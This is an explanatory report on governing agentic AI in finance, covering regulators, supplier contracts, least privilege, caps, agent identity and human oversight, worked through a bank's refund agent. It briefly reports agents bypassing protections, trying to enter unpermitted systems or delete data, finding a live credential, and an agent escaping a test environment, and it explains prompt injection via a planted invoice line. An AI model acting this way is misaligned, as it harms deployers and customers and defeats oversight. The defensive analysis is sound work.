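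The FCA also reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A supervisor can therefore ask a UK bank which manager's statement covers the refund agent. If two managers name each other, responsibility is as unclear within the bank as it is among the four firms.

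What counts as reasonable steps is less clear. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the FCA's findings on good practice in AI use did little to clarify what the regulator expects. His criticism appeared six days before the FCA published its page on agents.

The Information Commission (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, has also questioned firms at the start of the supply chain. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that on 8 October it announced enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. An ICO director said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", though the ICO had not found anyone in breach. The ICO acknowledged that current methods of training models make compliance with data protection law technically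 difficult, and opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code on agents.

A single agent can involve all four regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) repeats the regulators' example of a shopping assistant that raises data protection, financial, online safety and consumer law questions. A business may then have to meet four sets of expectations, and each regulator may expect another to act first.

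### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that there is always a deployer. A bank that deploys an agent, for example, chose it, connected it to customers' accounts and profits from it. The bank must follow payment, consumer and data protection law whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent makes the decision. A wronged customer needs to complain to only one firm, and she already knows which one. Because the bank bears the loss, it has a reason to choose careful suppliers, demand information from them and recover its costs when they are at fault. New rules dividing duties could weaken this incentive by giving the bank someone else to blame. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has likewise refused to treat agents as independent actors.

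In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for its legal obligations when it buys technology services. It also prescribes much of what the contracts for those services must contain. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect and audit the supplier.

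Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules relying on providers to disclose information do not adequately deal with fragmented responsibility, partly because no firm in the chain has all the necessary information. What firms do disclose may not mean much either. For example, the provider of a high-risk system has to state its accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to measure its accuracy against.

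They also cite the United States, where software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, who had little practical control over the software. Some faults are also easier to fix at the source. If a model tends to repeat sensitive training data, one correction by the developer is more reliable than separate safeguards at every firm that builds an agent on it.

The UK regulators also warned in a March paper of fragmented accountability across model providers, system providers and deployers, according to the law firm Ashurst. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers.

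The existing-law argument is convincing about who is answerable to the customer. It is much weaker on prevention, because a bank that accepts responsibility for a flaw in the model still cannot repair it. The argument also depends on the deployer's bargaining power. A large bank backed by DORA can insist on audit rights, but a company the size of PocketOS usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms or go without. A supervisor can therefore hold the deployer responsible in every case, but should not expect that alone to change what the other firms do.

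### Contract terms that a supervisor can demand

A financial supervisor usually has direct power over the bank but little over the software firm or the model developer, and it reaches them mainly through the bank's contracts. For a high-risk agent, a market surveillance authority can also ask the provider for the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires. The terms below suit the refund agent, and the numbers are illustrative.

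| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Disclose limits, test results and known failures, and keep them up to date | The software firm reports how often testers talked the agent into a forbidden refund |
| Access | Let the bank test the agent and see its tool calls | The bank runs 500 invented claims through a copy before each change |
| Notice of model updates | Announce changes in advance and keep the old version running meanwhile | The bank has 30 days' notice and may refuse the switch until its tests are complete |
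| Audit rights | Admit the bank, its auditor and the supervisor, and obtain the same rights from subcontractors | An auditor can check at the integrator's office who changed a permission |
| Named contact | Name a person and a deputy who have authority to act | The integrator's contact can withdraw the agent's payment permission at night |

The bank may have no contract with the model developer, so the software firm has to obtain matching terms and pass on what it learns. Delays can use up most of the notice period. Suppose the developer gives 30 days' notice. If the software firm tests for 12 days before telling the integrator, and the integrator tests for 10 days before telling the bank, the bank has eight days left. If both firms have to forward the notice within two days of receiving it, the bank has at least 26 days.

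Some developers will refuse to change their standard terms for a small software firm. The firm can then do part of the work itself, for example by running the same 200 test claims every night and investigating any change in the results. This could reveal that something had changed, though not what the developer had altered. If the firm cannot do even that, the supervisor can require the bank to limit the agent to tasks where an unexpected change would do little damage.

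A named contact is useful only if that person has the power to act. A general support address is not enough, nor is an account manager who has to ask the engineers for permission.

### A responsibility matrix for the refund agent

Because contracts set out duties by supplier but problems usually begin with an event, a supervisor can ask the bank for a matrix that lists likely events and names one party responsible for each step in handling them. The matrix below shows one workable division of duties, which neither the AI Act nor IMDA prescribes.

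| Event | Who tells the others | Who checks | Who decides | Who puts it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Model developer | Software firm | Bank | Software firm restores the old model |
| New tool | Integrator | Software firm | Bank | Integrator removes the tool |
| Changed threshold | Bank's refunds team | Bank's risk team | Bank's responsible manager | Integrator restores the old setting |
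| Complaint | Bank's complaints team | Bank's complaints team, with records from all suppliers | Bank | Bank repays the customer; software firm coordinates any repair |

When the model is updated, the software firm checks the update because it knows how the agent uses the model. The bank still decides when to switch to the new version, since it must answer to customers if refunds go wrong.

The integrator announces a new tool because it connects the tool to the agent, but other firms should also check its work. If the integrator adds a tool that can reopen closed accounts, for example, the software firm can test whether the agent calls the tool at the wrong moment, and the bank has to consider whether the tool changes the agent's legal classification.

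A changed threshold is easy to overlook because no supplier needs to release new software. Suppose the bank raises the limit for human approval from 200 to 500 euros, and 300 of the 400 larger daily cases fall between those amounts. Overseers would then review 100 cases a day instead of 400, and the agent could pay out up to 150,000 euros more a day without human approval. If the refunds team both wants the change and approves it, nobody has a reason to do this calculation. The matrix therefore assigns the check to the risk team.

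A customer who complains should never have to find out which firm caused the error. The bank needs its suppliers' records in time to answer her. EU payment law normally gives a bank 15 business days to reply to complaints about payment rights, so a contract that gives the software firm 30 days to hand over its records allows too much time. The firms can settle who finally bears the cost after the bank has repaid her.

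### Finding a duty that nobody holds

An empty cell is the easiest problem to spot in the matrix. A cell with two names can be just as bad, because each firm may leave the task to the other. The supervisor should ask the firms separately who performs each step and compare their answers. If the bank says the software firm tests new tools, and the software firm says the integrator does, then probably neither the software firm nor the integrator tests them.

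The matrix can also assign a duty to a party that cannot perform it. To check for this, the supervisor can ask what information each party receives, what it can change and when it last made a change. For example, a bank cannot decide on model updates if it learns of them only after they have taken effect. The supervisor can also ask each firm when it learned of the last real update, tested it and approved it, and request the messages or test results that prove those dates.

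The AI Act requires the provider and the deployer of a high-risk agent each to keep the logs under their control, which can leave a gap. If the software that records payments runs on the integrator's computers, the software firm and the bank can both say that they don't control its logs. The bank's contract with the integrator therefore has to cover those logs.

Gaps can also arise between tasks that the firms have assigned correctly. Suppose the developer updates the model, the integrator adds a tool and the bank raises the approval threshold, all in the same month. The responsible firm tests each change and finds no problem. But the updated model may use the new tool more often, and the overseers may not see the resulting payments because they fall below the higher threshold. Nobody in the matrix has to test the three changes together. IMDA warns in its May update that, in complex systems,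 a change to one agent can have cascading effects across connected workflows. It recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a review.

When the supervisor finds such a gap, it should have the bank assign the duty to the firm that can perform it. The integrator is a natural choice for the combined test, since it can run the model, the tools and the bank's settings together. If the integrator refuses, the bank has to run the test itself or postpone two of the three changes.

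## Setting the limits of an agent's authority and identifying it

Whoever runs the combined test will miss some faults, and limits on an agent's authority reduce the damage those faults can do. They also reduce the need for human oversight, because nobody has to review an action the agent cannot take. If the refund agent has no tool for closing accounts, the bank doesn't need an overseer to catch wrongful closures. In the 9,600 small cases a day that no overseer sees, only a limit in the software can stop a wrong payment before it leaves the bank. A supervisor should therefore decide what an agent may do before deciding who oversees it.

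### Limits that a supervisor can require

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and permissions its task needs. The Financial Stability Board's June draft applies this principle to agents and their sub-agents. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists it first, ahead of traceable identity and auditability.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. A calendar assistant, for example, may be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

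Under the guidance, designers should give every agent its own identity, keep its permissions to a minimum, and build in points where a person can interrupt it. Deployers should give the agent little access at first and widen it in stages, set constraints that the agent cannot override, and check its permissions on every request.

The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the refund agent, which reads customers' transactions and pays out money. But in the same guidance, they recommend special credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, safeguards that would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. A financial supervisor could treat the low-risk recommendation as a default and require the bank to justify giving an agent any riskier task.

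Under the related principle of least agency, an agent should have no more freedom to decide and act on its own than its task needs. The consultancy Forrester calls this "a fundamental building block of agentic design" in *Intent is the new epicenter of agentic security*. Least privilege determines which accounts the refund agent can reach. A designer applying least agency would also ask whether the agent needs to choose the refund amount, since ordinary software can refund the exact amount of a duplicate charge.

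Several of the Financial Stability Board's June recommendations limit agency in this sense. They include prohibiting certain actions, having a person carry out payments that an agent prepares, and restricting an agent's contact with outside systems until the institution is confident that it is safe. According to The Express Tribune, the final guidance in October added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

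The simplest limit is a list of permitted tools. It is safer than a list of forbidden ones, which stops only the misuse that someone foresaw. The design of each tool also limits what an agent can do. A "make a payment" tool that accepts any account number and amount gives the refund agent much of the payment system's power. A narrower tool would accept only the reference number of an existing charge. The payment software would then look up the account that paid the charge and return no more than the original sum to it. A fraudster could no longer talk the agent into paying a different account.

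A spending cap limits the size of a single payment or the total spent over a period, while a rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Rate limits are useful where the harm isn't financial. If a bank's agent can open at most 500 customer records an hour, it could copy 4,000 in an eight-hour night, but not the whole database.

Limits can also apply to credentials, the digital keys or tokens that prove to another system that an agent may use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. The receiving system should check permission at each request. If it checks only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit a permission after it has been withdrawn.

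Firms also need to separate test systems from live ones. No credential that a test agent can reach should work on the live system. Separate computers are not enough if the agent can find a credential for the live system, as the PocketOS agent did.

A staged release loosens these limits gradually. The refund agent might spend two weeks proposing refunds that staff pay, then a month paying refunds of up to 50 euros itself to 5% of customers, before the bank raises the cap to 200 euros. The bank should decide in advance which results would move the agent forward a stage and which would move it back. Otherwise, the bank will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

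### Limits outside the model and instructions to it

To impose its 200-euro limit, the bank could have the software firm write "never pay more than 200 euros without approval" into the agent's instructions, or have the payment software reject any request for more than 200 euros.

The instruction reaches the model as text, together with the customer's message, the transaction records and whatever else the tools return. All of that text affects the model's output, so some of it can outweigh the instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants commands in material that the agent will read. A hotel invoice might include the sentence "the bank has already approved this refund". The check in the payment software compares two numbers and doesn't use the invoice, so the invoice's wording can't affect the result.

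DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Financial Stability Board's final guidance in which a large life insurer tested its agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say an agent may also bypass its instructions in pursuit of its goal, without any attacker. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, acknowledges that developers have more work to do against prompt injection and points deployers to established controls outside the model, such as least privilege and isolated environments.

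Even a very reliable instruction is a poor way to limit an agent's authority, because attackers can keep trying. If each fraudulent message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the instruction, and a fraudster automates 5,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%.

A supervisor should not count instructions as limits on an agent's authority, but instructions are still useful. They make forbidden requests rarer and cover matters that a simple check cannot, such as whether a customer's story is plausible.

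A control outside the agent's model isn't necessarily a firm boundary either. The joint guidance suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and machine learning filters to catch prohibited behaviour. Both may catch mistakes that a fixed rule would miss, but an attacker may be able to fool them too, so the refund cap needs a fixed rule.

Fixed rules also have weaknesses. A 150-euro payment on a false but believable claim passes the 200-euro check. A rule is useless if the agent can avoid it, for example by reaching the payment system through another tool or by changing its own permissions. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Firms therefore have to keep testing their barriers against the newest models, which may get past barriers that contained earlier ones.

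To find out whether a bank's payment software enforces an agent's 200-euro limit, a supervisor can ask the bank to send a 201-euro request to a test copy of the software, bypassing the model. If the software pays, the limit is only an instruction to the model. Watching the agent decline a 201-euro claim would not reveal this, because the model may just be following that instruction.

### Identifying an agent

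The payment software can apply the refund agent's limits only if it can identify which agent sent a request and on whose behalf. Identifying both takes four steps.

An agent should have a unique identifier that others cannot easily forge. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. The agent's software signs a request with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature with the matching public key. A bank that uses an agent to handle refunds, for example, would keep a register of approved agents and their keys, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any key that isn't on it. If the bank runs several copies of the agent, each copy needs its own identifier. The register should also show each copy's model version, instructions and tools.

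The next step is to link the identifier to a responsible firm and person. For the refund agent, the register would name the bank, the manager who is accountable for refunds and a deputy. When an agent deals with other companies, those companies also need to be able to check the link. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for shared technical systems outside the agents, partly so that people can attribute actions to a particular agent, its user or another party.

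The third step is a delegated credential that states what someone has authorised the agent to do, since identity alone doesn't establish this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and a delegation token records that this user has authorised this agent within certain limits. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in everyday language into precise access settings that people can check. For example, "refund small duplicate charges" would have to become a list of accounts, amounts and dates before software could enforce it.

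Their design suits a personal agent, whose user grants the authority. With the refund agent, the bank authorises the payments, and the customer's login should determine whose transactions the agent can read. If the software checks only the agent's own permissions, a customer could persuade the agent to show her a stranger's transactions, which she couldn't open herself. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The credential for each conversation should therefore cover only the logged-in customer's accounts.

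The last step is to narrow the authority whenever one agent calls another. The second agent should receive only permissions that the first agent holds and that the new task requires. For example, the fraud-checking agent needs to read one claim for a few minutes but does not need permission to make payments. The joint guidance adds that each delegation should have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what. Firms should also divide spending limits among the agents that receive them. If the refund agent could still pay 180,000 euros today and passed that full limit to each of three payment agents, they could pay 540,000 euros between them.

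The fraud-checking agent may belong to another company, whose software must be able to read the bank's credential. No settled standard exists for this. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. Until a standard emerges, a supervisor would do better to require the four steps than to prescribe a technical format.

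### A specification for the refund agent

A bank can fit the whole specification on one page. The responsible manager approves it, the integrator enters it, and software outside the model enforces the limits. The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, version 4.1, with a separate identifier for each running copy |
| Responsible person | The bank's head of refunds; named deputy |
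| Permitted accounts | Money leaves only the bank's refunds account and goes only to the customer account that paid the charge |
| Permitted tools | Read the logged-in customer's transactions, the refund rules and the merchant's earlier disputes; call the fraud-checking agent; refund an existing charge |
| Cap per refund | €200 |
| Cap per customer | €200 in any 30 days, counting refunds by all the bank's agents |
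| Daily total | €180,000 in any 24 hours, for all copies together |
| Refunds above either €200 cap | Single-use credential, issued after an overseer consents |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the responsible person renews the authority |

The daily total limits losses from refunds that no person approves to €180,000 a day. Without it, losses could reach 9,600 × €200 = €1.92 million a day at the agent's usual volume. A fault that paid €200 on every small claim would reach the limit after 900 payments, or two and a quarter hours at 400 cases an hour.

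The wording "in any 24 hours" matters because, if the total reset at midnight, the same fault could cause payments of 180,000 euros between 21:45 and midnight and another 180,000 by 02:15. The wording "for all copies together" also matters, because three copies with separate counters could pay 540,000 euros.

The daily total also limits the harm from later changes. If the bank raised both 200-euro caps to 500 euros, the largest unapproved daily loss would still be 180,000 euros. However, this figure doesn't cover the larger refunds that overseers approve, which need a separate total. Spending caps also don't limit the harm from leaked customer records.

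A tight limit can also delay valid refunds. Suppose the agent normally pays 4,000 small refunds a day, averaging 30 euros, for a total of 120,000 euros. If a hotel chain overcharges 1,000 customers by 150 euros each, the day's valid refunds come to 270,000 euros. The agent would stop at its limit of 180,000 euros, and honest customers would have to wait. The responsible manager should be able to raise the limit for that day, provided that the increase expires automatically and the agent cannot grant it.

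### How limits and identities fail

Permissions tend to accumulate, as when an integrator gives the refund agent access to old accounts for a three-week project and nobody removes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and the organisation checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because the records show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

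Expiry dates help, but managers may renew permissions without reading them. A supervisor can ask the bank to list the permissions the agent had at launch, those it has today and those it used in the past 90 days. The bank should have to justify any permission the agent has not used. Some unused permissions will be legitimate, such as access to a tool for a rare type of dispute, and the bank can issue credentials for those when a case arises.

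Firms share credentials between agents because it saves work. If a refund agent and two others use one key, the payment software cannot distinguish them or apply a separate limit to each, and cancelling the key if it is stolen stops all three. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

An identifier may name the software but not a person who is responsible for it. The register might still list the owner as "payments platform team" two years after the bank dissolved that team. A valid signature doesn't help, because it shows only which key was used to sign the request. One remedy is to link the agent's credentials to the staff directory, so that they cannot be renewed once the named manager and deputy have both left. The supervisor can also check the entry by telephoning the person on the register and asking for the agent's daily total.

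### Traceability and users' privacy

The refund agent's identifier adds little to what the bank already knows about its customers. The main privacy risk comes from sharing records with suppliers. To investigate a fault, the software firm usually needs the agent's version, its permissions and the sequence of tool calls, but rarely the customer's name. The bank can replace the name with a code and keep the key, so it can still trace a payment when the customer complains.

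Personal agents are harder to identify without compromising their users' privacy. If a customer's shopping agent showed the same identifier to every shop, the shops could combine their records and track her across the internet. The agent could instead use a different identifier with each shop. The company that issued the identifiers would keep the link to her identity and disclose it only in response to a lawful request. A credential could also prove, without revealing her name, that the agent may spend up to 100 euros.

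This arrangement is risky because the issuer would hold a record of who uses which agent, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. A defrauded shop would also have to wait for the issuer's answer, and would get none if the issuer had shut down or ignored requests from abroad.

How much identification an agent needs should therefore depend on what it does. An agent that only reads public web pages can usually remain anonymous. An agent that pays, borrows or signs contracts should carry a credential that can be traced to an accountable party, though the business it deals with doesn't need to know who that is unless something goes wrong.

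## Choosing the form of human oversight

Software limits prevent the refund agent from taking certain actions. The bank still has to decide which of the remaining actions need a person's approval first and which ones staff can check later. A supervisor that requires only "human oversight" leaves this decision to the bank, because the term covers anything from approving every payment to reading a monthly report.

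### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, so it will cover the bank's credit-scoring agent but probably not its refund agent. The provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

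The provider can build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the credit-scoring agent, the software firm might build a button that withdraws a score and specify that a loan officer must compare the score with the applicant's income documents. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

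As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
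- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the overseer must be able to step in but need not approve anything in advance. A supervisory authority that wants to require a person to approve particular actions therefore needs another legal basis.

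### Four forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board's June draft is more specific about what the overseer does. It lists several common forms of oversight, four of which describe a person's continuing role.

| Form | What people do | A suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps monitor the system | A bank with too many AI systems for staff to watch directly |
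| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A customer service chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has, set its limits and manage its overall effect | A highly autonomous agent |

The draft also lists kill switches and ways for customers to appeal.

One agent can need several of these forms. The refund agent needs human consent for only 400 of its 10,000 daily decisions, so it is not human-in-the-loop under the draft's definition. The bank may well describe it that way anyway. Large refunds have a human in the loop, small ones have at most a human on the loop, and the manager who set the 200-euro threshold is in command. A supervisor should ask which form applies to each action rather than accept one label for the whole agent.

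AI-in-the-loop saves the most staff time, but people may see only what the monitoring software flags. If that software runs on the same model as the refund agent, both may miss the same forged invoice. Under the draft, machines may do most of the active monitoring, but the institution and the individuals responsible remain ultimately accountable.

The draft also recommends defining when an agent should move from one form of oversight to another. The bank could decide, for example, that if overseers reject more than 5% of large refunds in a week, the approval threshold falls from 200 to 100 euros until someone finds the cause.

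### The industry's comments and the final guidance

In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents banks and other capital market firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to avoid wording that might seem to require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses and internal productivity tools, automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may be effective and may be easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing. For agents, it wanted human oversight to be judged by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists.

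JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* took a similar position. The bank called human approval an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions, but warned that it has practical limits where agents work with other agents. It recommended adding preventive controls and automatic escalation.

Banks have an obvious interest in this argument because they would have to pay for the extra reviewers, but they are right that a pointless review step protects nobody. A supervisor can accept GFMA's argument and let a bank replace a manual review with automated monitoring once the bank has shown that the monitoring catches the relevant errors. Banks that ask to be judged by results have little reason to object to providing that evidence.

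Both respondents also opposed the draft's suggestion to treat agents as "synthetic employees". They thought firms should focus on the capabilities that make an agent's actions traceable and make someone accountable for them. The suggestion did have some merit. As TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* pointed out, it based the governance of agents mainly on identity, access rights and the assignment of responsibility, which firms already manage for their staff.

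The analogy works poorly for judgment. A new clerk who hears "clear the backlog by Friday" knows this doesn't mean paying every claim, but an agent might pay them all. The final guidance dropped the suggestion.

The Financial Stability Board also strengthened its advice on approvals. Its June draft mentioned human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, but only as something some institutions do. The final version adds risk-based approval triggers and calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. The Board attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

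DIGIT reports that oversight should still be proportionate to an application's risks, complexity and autonomy, which leaves firms some discretion. But written triggers for human approval let a supervisor check whether a bank follows its own policy. The supervisor can ask for the list of triggers, pick last month's payments that met one, and see whether anyone approved them. This check is not possible if the policy only requires human involvement "where appropriate".

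### The objection that nobody can follow an agent in real time

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely on their own. Article 14 assumes that an overseer can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and undo what it does. The credit-scoring agent fits these assumptions well because its score stays on the loan officer's screen until she acts on it, and she can ignore it.

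The refund agent fits them badly. It makes a decision every 8.6 seconds, and each decision takes five steps, so an overseer watching a live feed would have less than two seconds per step. While she spent three minutes on one case, the agent would decide about 20 more. She also couldn't reverse some mistakes, such as a leak of customer records.

The objection is stronger against live monitoring than against the text of Article 14, which does not require anyone to watch every step. A provider can also hold an action until a person has reviewed it, so the overseer has time to assess the action and can still stop it.

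Holding single actions for review doesn't help with harm that appears only across many of them. Suppose the refund agent pays more often when customers argue than when they accept the first answer. Each payment might look reasonable to a reviewer, and the unfairness would become visible only when someone compared hundreds of cases.

### Oversight before and after the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that reacting to an agent's behaviour is not enough. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she may discover too late that it has been careless with unpublished work.

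Under one proposal, the human overseer does much of her work before the agent starts. She writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her, and the agent works within it. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices, then revises the agenda for the next round.

Managers already delegate to staff in roughly this way, by setting goals and limits and later assessing the results. But employees pick up much that nobody writes down, and a manager can correct a misunderstanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliable with an agent, so the principal has to make the broader purposes explicit. They borrow the example of a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every pedestrian and junction but fails to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than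 quickly.

For the refund agent, the bank's agenda could include a rule (refund only existing charges), a value (treat similar claims alike, however much the customer argues) and an escalation condition (pass a customer's third claim in a month to a person). Software can enforce the rule and the escalation condition. The value has to go into the model's instructions, so the bank needs to inspect the results to see whether the agent follows it.

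Inspecting a sample of decisions takes little staff time but can be slow to reveal a fault. If the bank reads 1% of the 9,600 small cases each day, it reads 96, which takes 4.8 hours at three minutes each. If a faulty update makes 10% of small decisions wrong, a reviewer who recognises every error has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 96 (1 − 0.9^96). If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is about 38% on any one day and 91% over five days. After five days, the agent will have made about 240 wrong decisions.

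Baum and colleagues identify four places where this form of oversight can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the bank, a manager could leave out a rule, the integrator could turn a rule into the wrong setting, the agent could break a rule, or the sample could go unread. Each failure points to a different person or firm, so the list is useful when four firms share the work.

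Baum and colleagues consider their proposal arguably in line with Article 14. That is plausible if the agenda includes escalation conditions that bring a person in while the agent is running. A written agenda and later inspection would not be enough on their own, because the overseer of a high-risk system must also be able to override and stop it during use. They present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention.

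### Where to place approval checkpoints

At an approval checkpoint, the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. JPMorgan Chase suggests placing checkpoints according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. The triggers below apply similar criteria to the refund agent, and add novelty and departure from the plan. The settings are illustrative.

| Trigger | Checkpoint for the refund agent | How software detects it |
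|---|---|---|
| Value | A refund above €200, or one that takes a customer's 30-day total above €200 | Adds up the amounts |
| Irreversibility | Sending a customer's records to a hotel, if the bank ever adds such a tool | Looks the tool up in a list of irreversible ones |
| Novelty | The first 50 uses of a new tool | Counts earlier uses |
| Departure from the plan | Requesting two-year-old transactions to settle last week's duplicate charge | Compares the request with the permitted steps for that type of claim |
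| Effect on a person's rights | Rejecting a claim as suspected fraud | Reads the proposed outcome before it takes effect |

Value is the easiest trigger to apply, but it works only on payments. If the agent wrongly refuses a 150-euro claim, no payment triggers the checkpoint. The bank can't have a person approve every refusal. If the agent pays 4,000 of the 9,600 small claims, up to 5,600 customers a day receive nothing, and reviewing them all would take 280 hours. A practical compromise is to require approval when the agent treats a customer as a suspected fraudster, which could affect her access to banking, and to give other refused customers an easy way to appeal to a person.

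The plan must come from outside the agent, because a model that can rewrite its own plan halfway through a case can always change the plan to match its actions. The bank can fix the permitted steps for each type of claim, or require approval for any change of plan. The novelty trigger should rely on something that software can count. A model's stated confidence is a useful extra signal, but it may be just as high when the model has misjudged a deceptive claim.

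A checkpoint usually works best just before the action takes effect, when the agent has gathered the evidence. Asking for consent at each of five steps in 400 cases a day would produce 2,000 requests, most for harmless lookups. Asking only at the start would be worse, because the overseer would be approving a payment before anyone had looked at the transactions.

Each approval should cover one exact action. If an overseer approves a refund of 340 euros for a particular hotel charge and the agent then requests 430 euros, the payment software should require a new approval. If nobody responds, the payment should stay on hold. A long delay can harm an honest customer who needs the money for rent, so unanswered requests should pass to a second overseer after, say, four hours.

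### How many reviewers the refund agent needs

The number of reviewers a checkpoint needs is the number of cases a day times the minutes per case, divided by the minutes each reviewer can work a day, rounded up. Reviewing the 4% of decisions above 200 euros means 400 reviews a day. At three minutes each, they take 20 hours, which requires four reviewers who can each work six hours a day.

| Share of decisions reviewed | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty |
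|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 20 | 4 |
| 7% | 700 | 35 | 6 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 17 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 84 |

The 4% row covers only single refunds above 200 euros. If the 30-day total and the other triggers add 300 cases a day, the bank needs six reviewers. The agent also runs at weekends, so to have four reviewers on duty every day, each working five days a week, the bank must employ six people before allowing for holidays and illness.

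The three-minute review time is an assumption, and it affects the number of reviewers needed as much as the share of cases reviewed does. If a proper check takes five minutes, 400 reviews need six reviewers instead of four. A bank should time careful reviews of real cases before it sets the threshold. Otherwise, it will end up fitting the review time to the number of staff it has.

Surges are harder to plan for. Suppose a hotel chain overcharges 1,000 customers by 250 euros each, and they all claim on the same day. The four reviewers face 1,400 cases, which would take 70 hours to review, but they have only 24 hours between them. They can spend about one minute on each case, or keep to three minutes and end the day with a backlog of 46 hours. They have four spare hours on a normal day, so the backlog would take 12 days to clear. The bank could instead train staff from other teams to help,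 or have one person verify the hotel's error and approve the matching claims as a group.

A supervisor can use the same arithmetic to test what a bank reports. If one reviewer approved 400 refunds in a six-hour working day, they had an average of 54 seconds available for each. Reviews that short aren't necessarily poor, but the bank should have to explain how the reviewer read the customer's message, the transactions and the refund rules in that time.

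### What an overseer needs

The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes oversight as meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Ability depends partly on time, which the bank can calculate as above, and partly on competence. A refund reviewer has to know the refund rules, the common kinds of fraud and the mistakes this agent tends to make. The software firm may know the agent's mistakes better than the bank, so the bank should ask the firm about them when it writes the reviewers' training.

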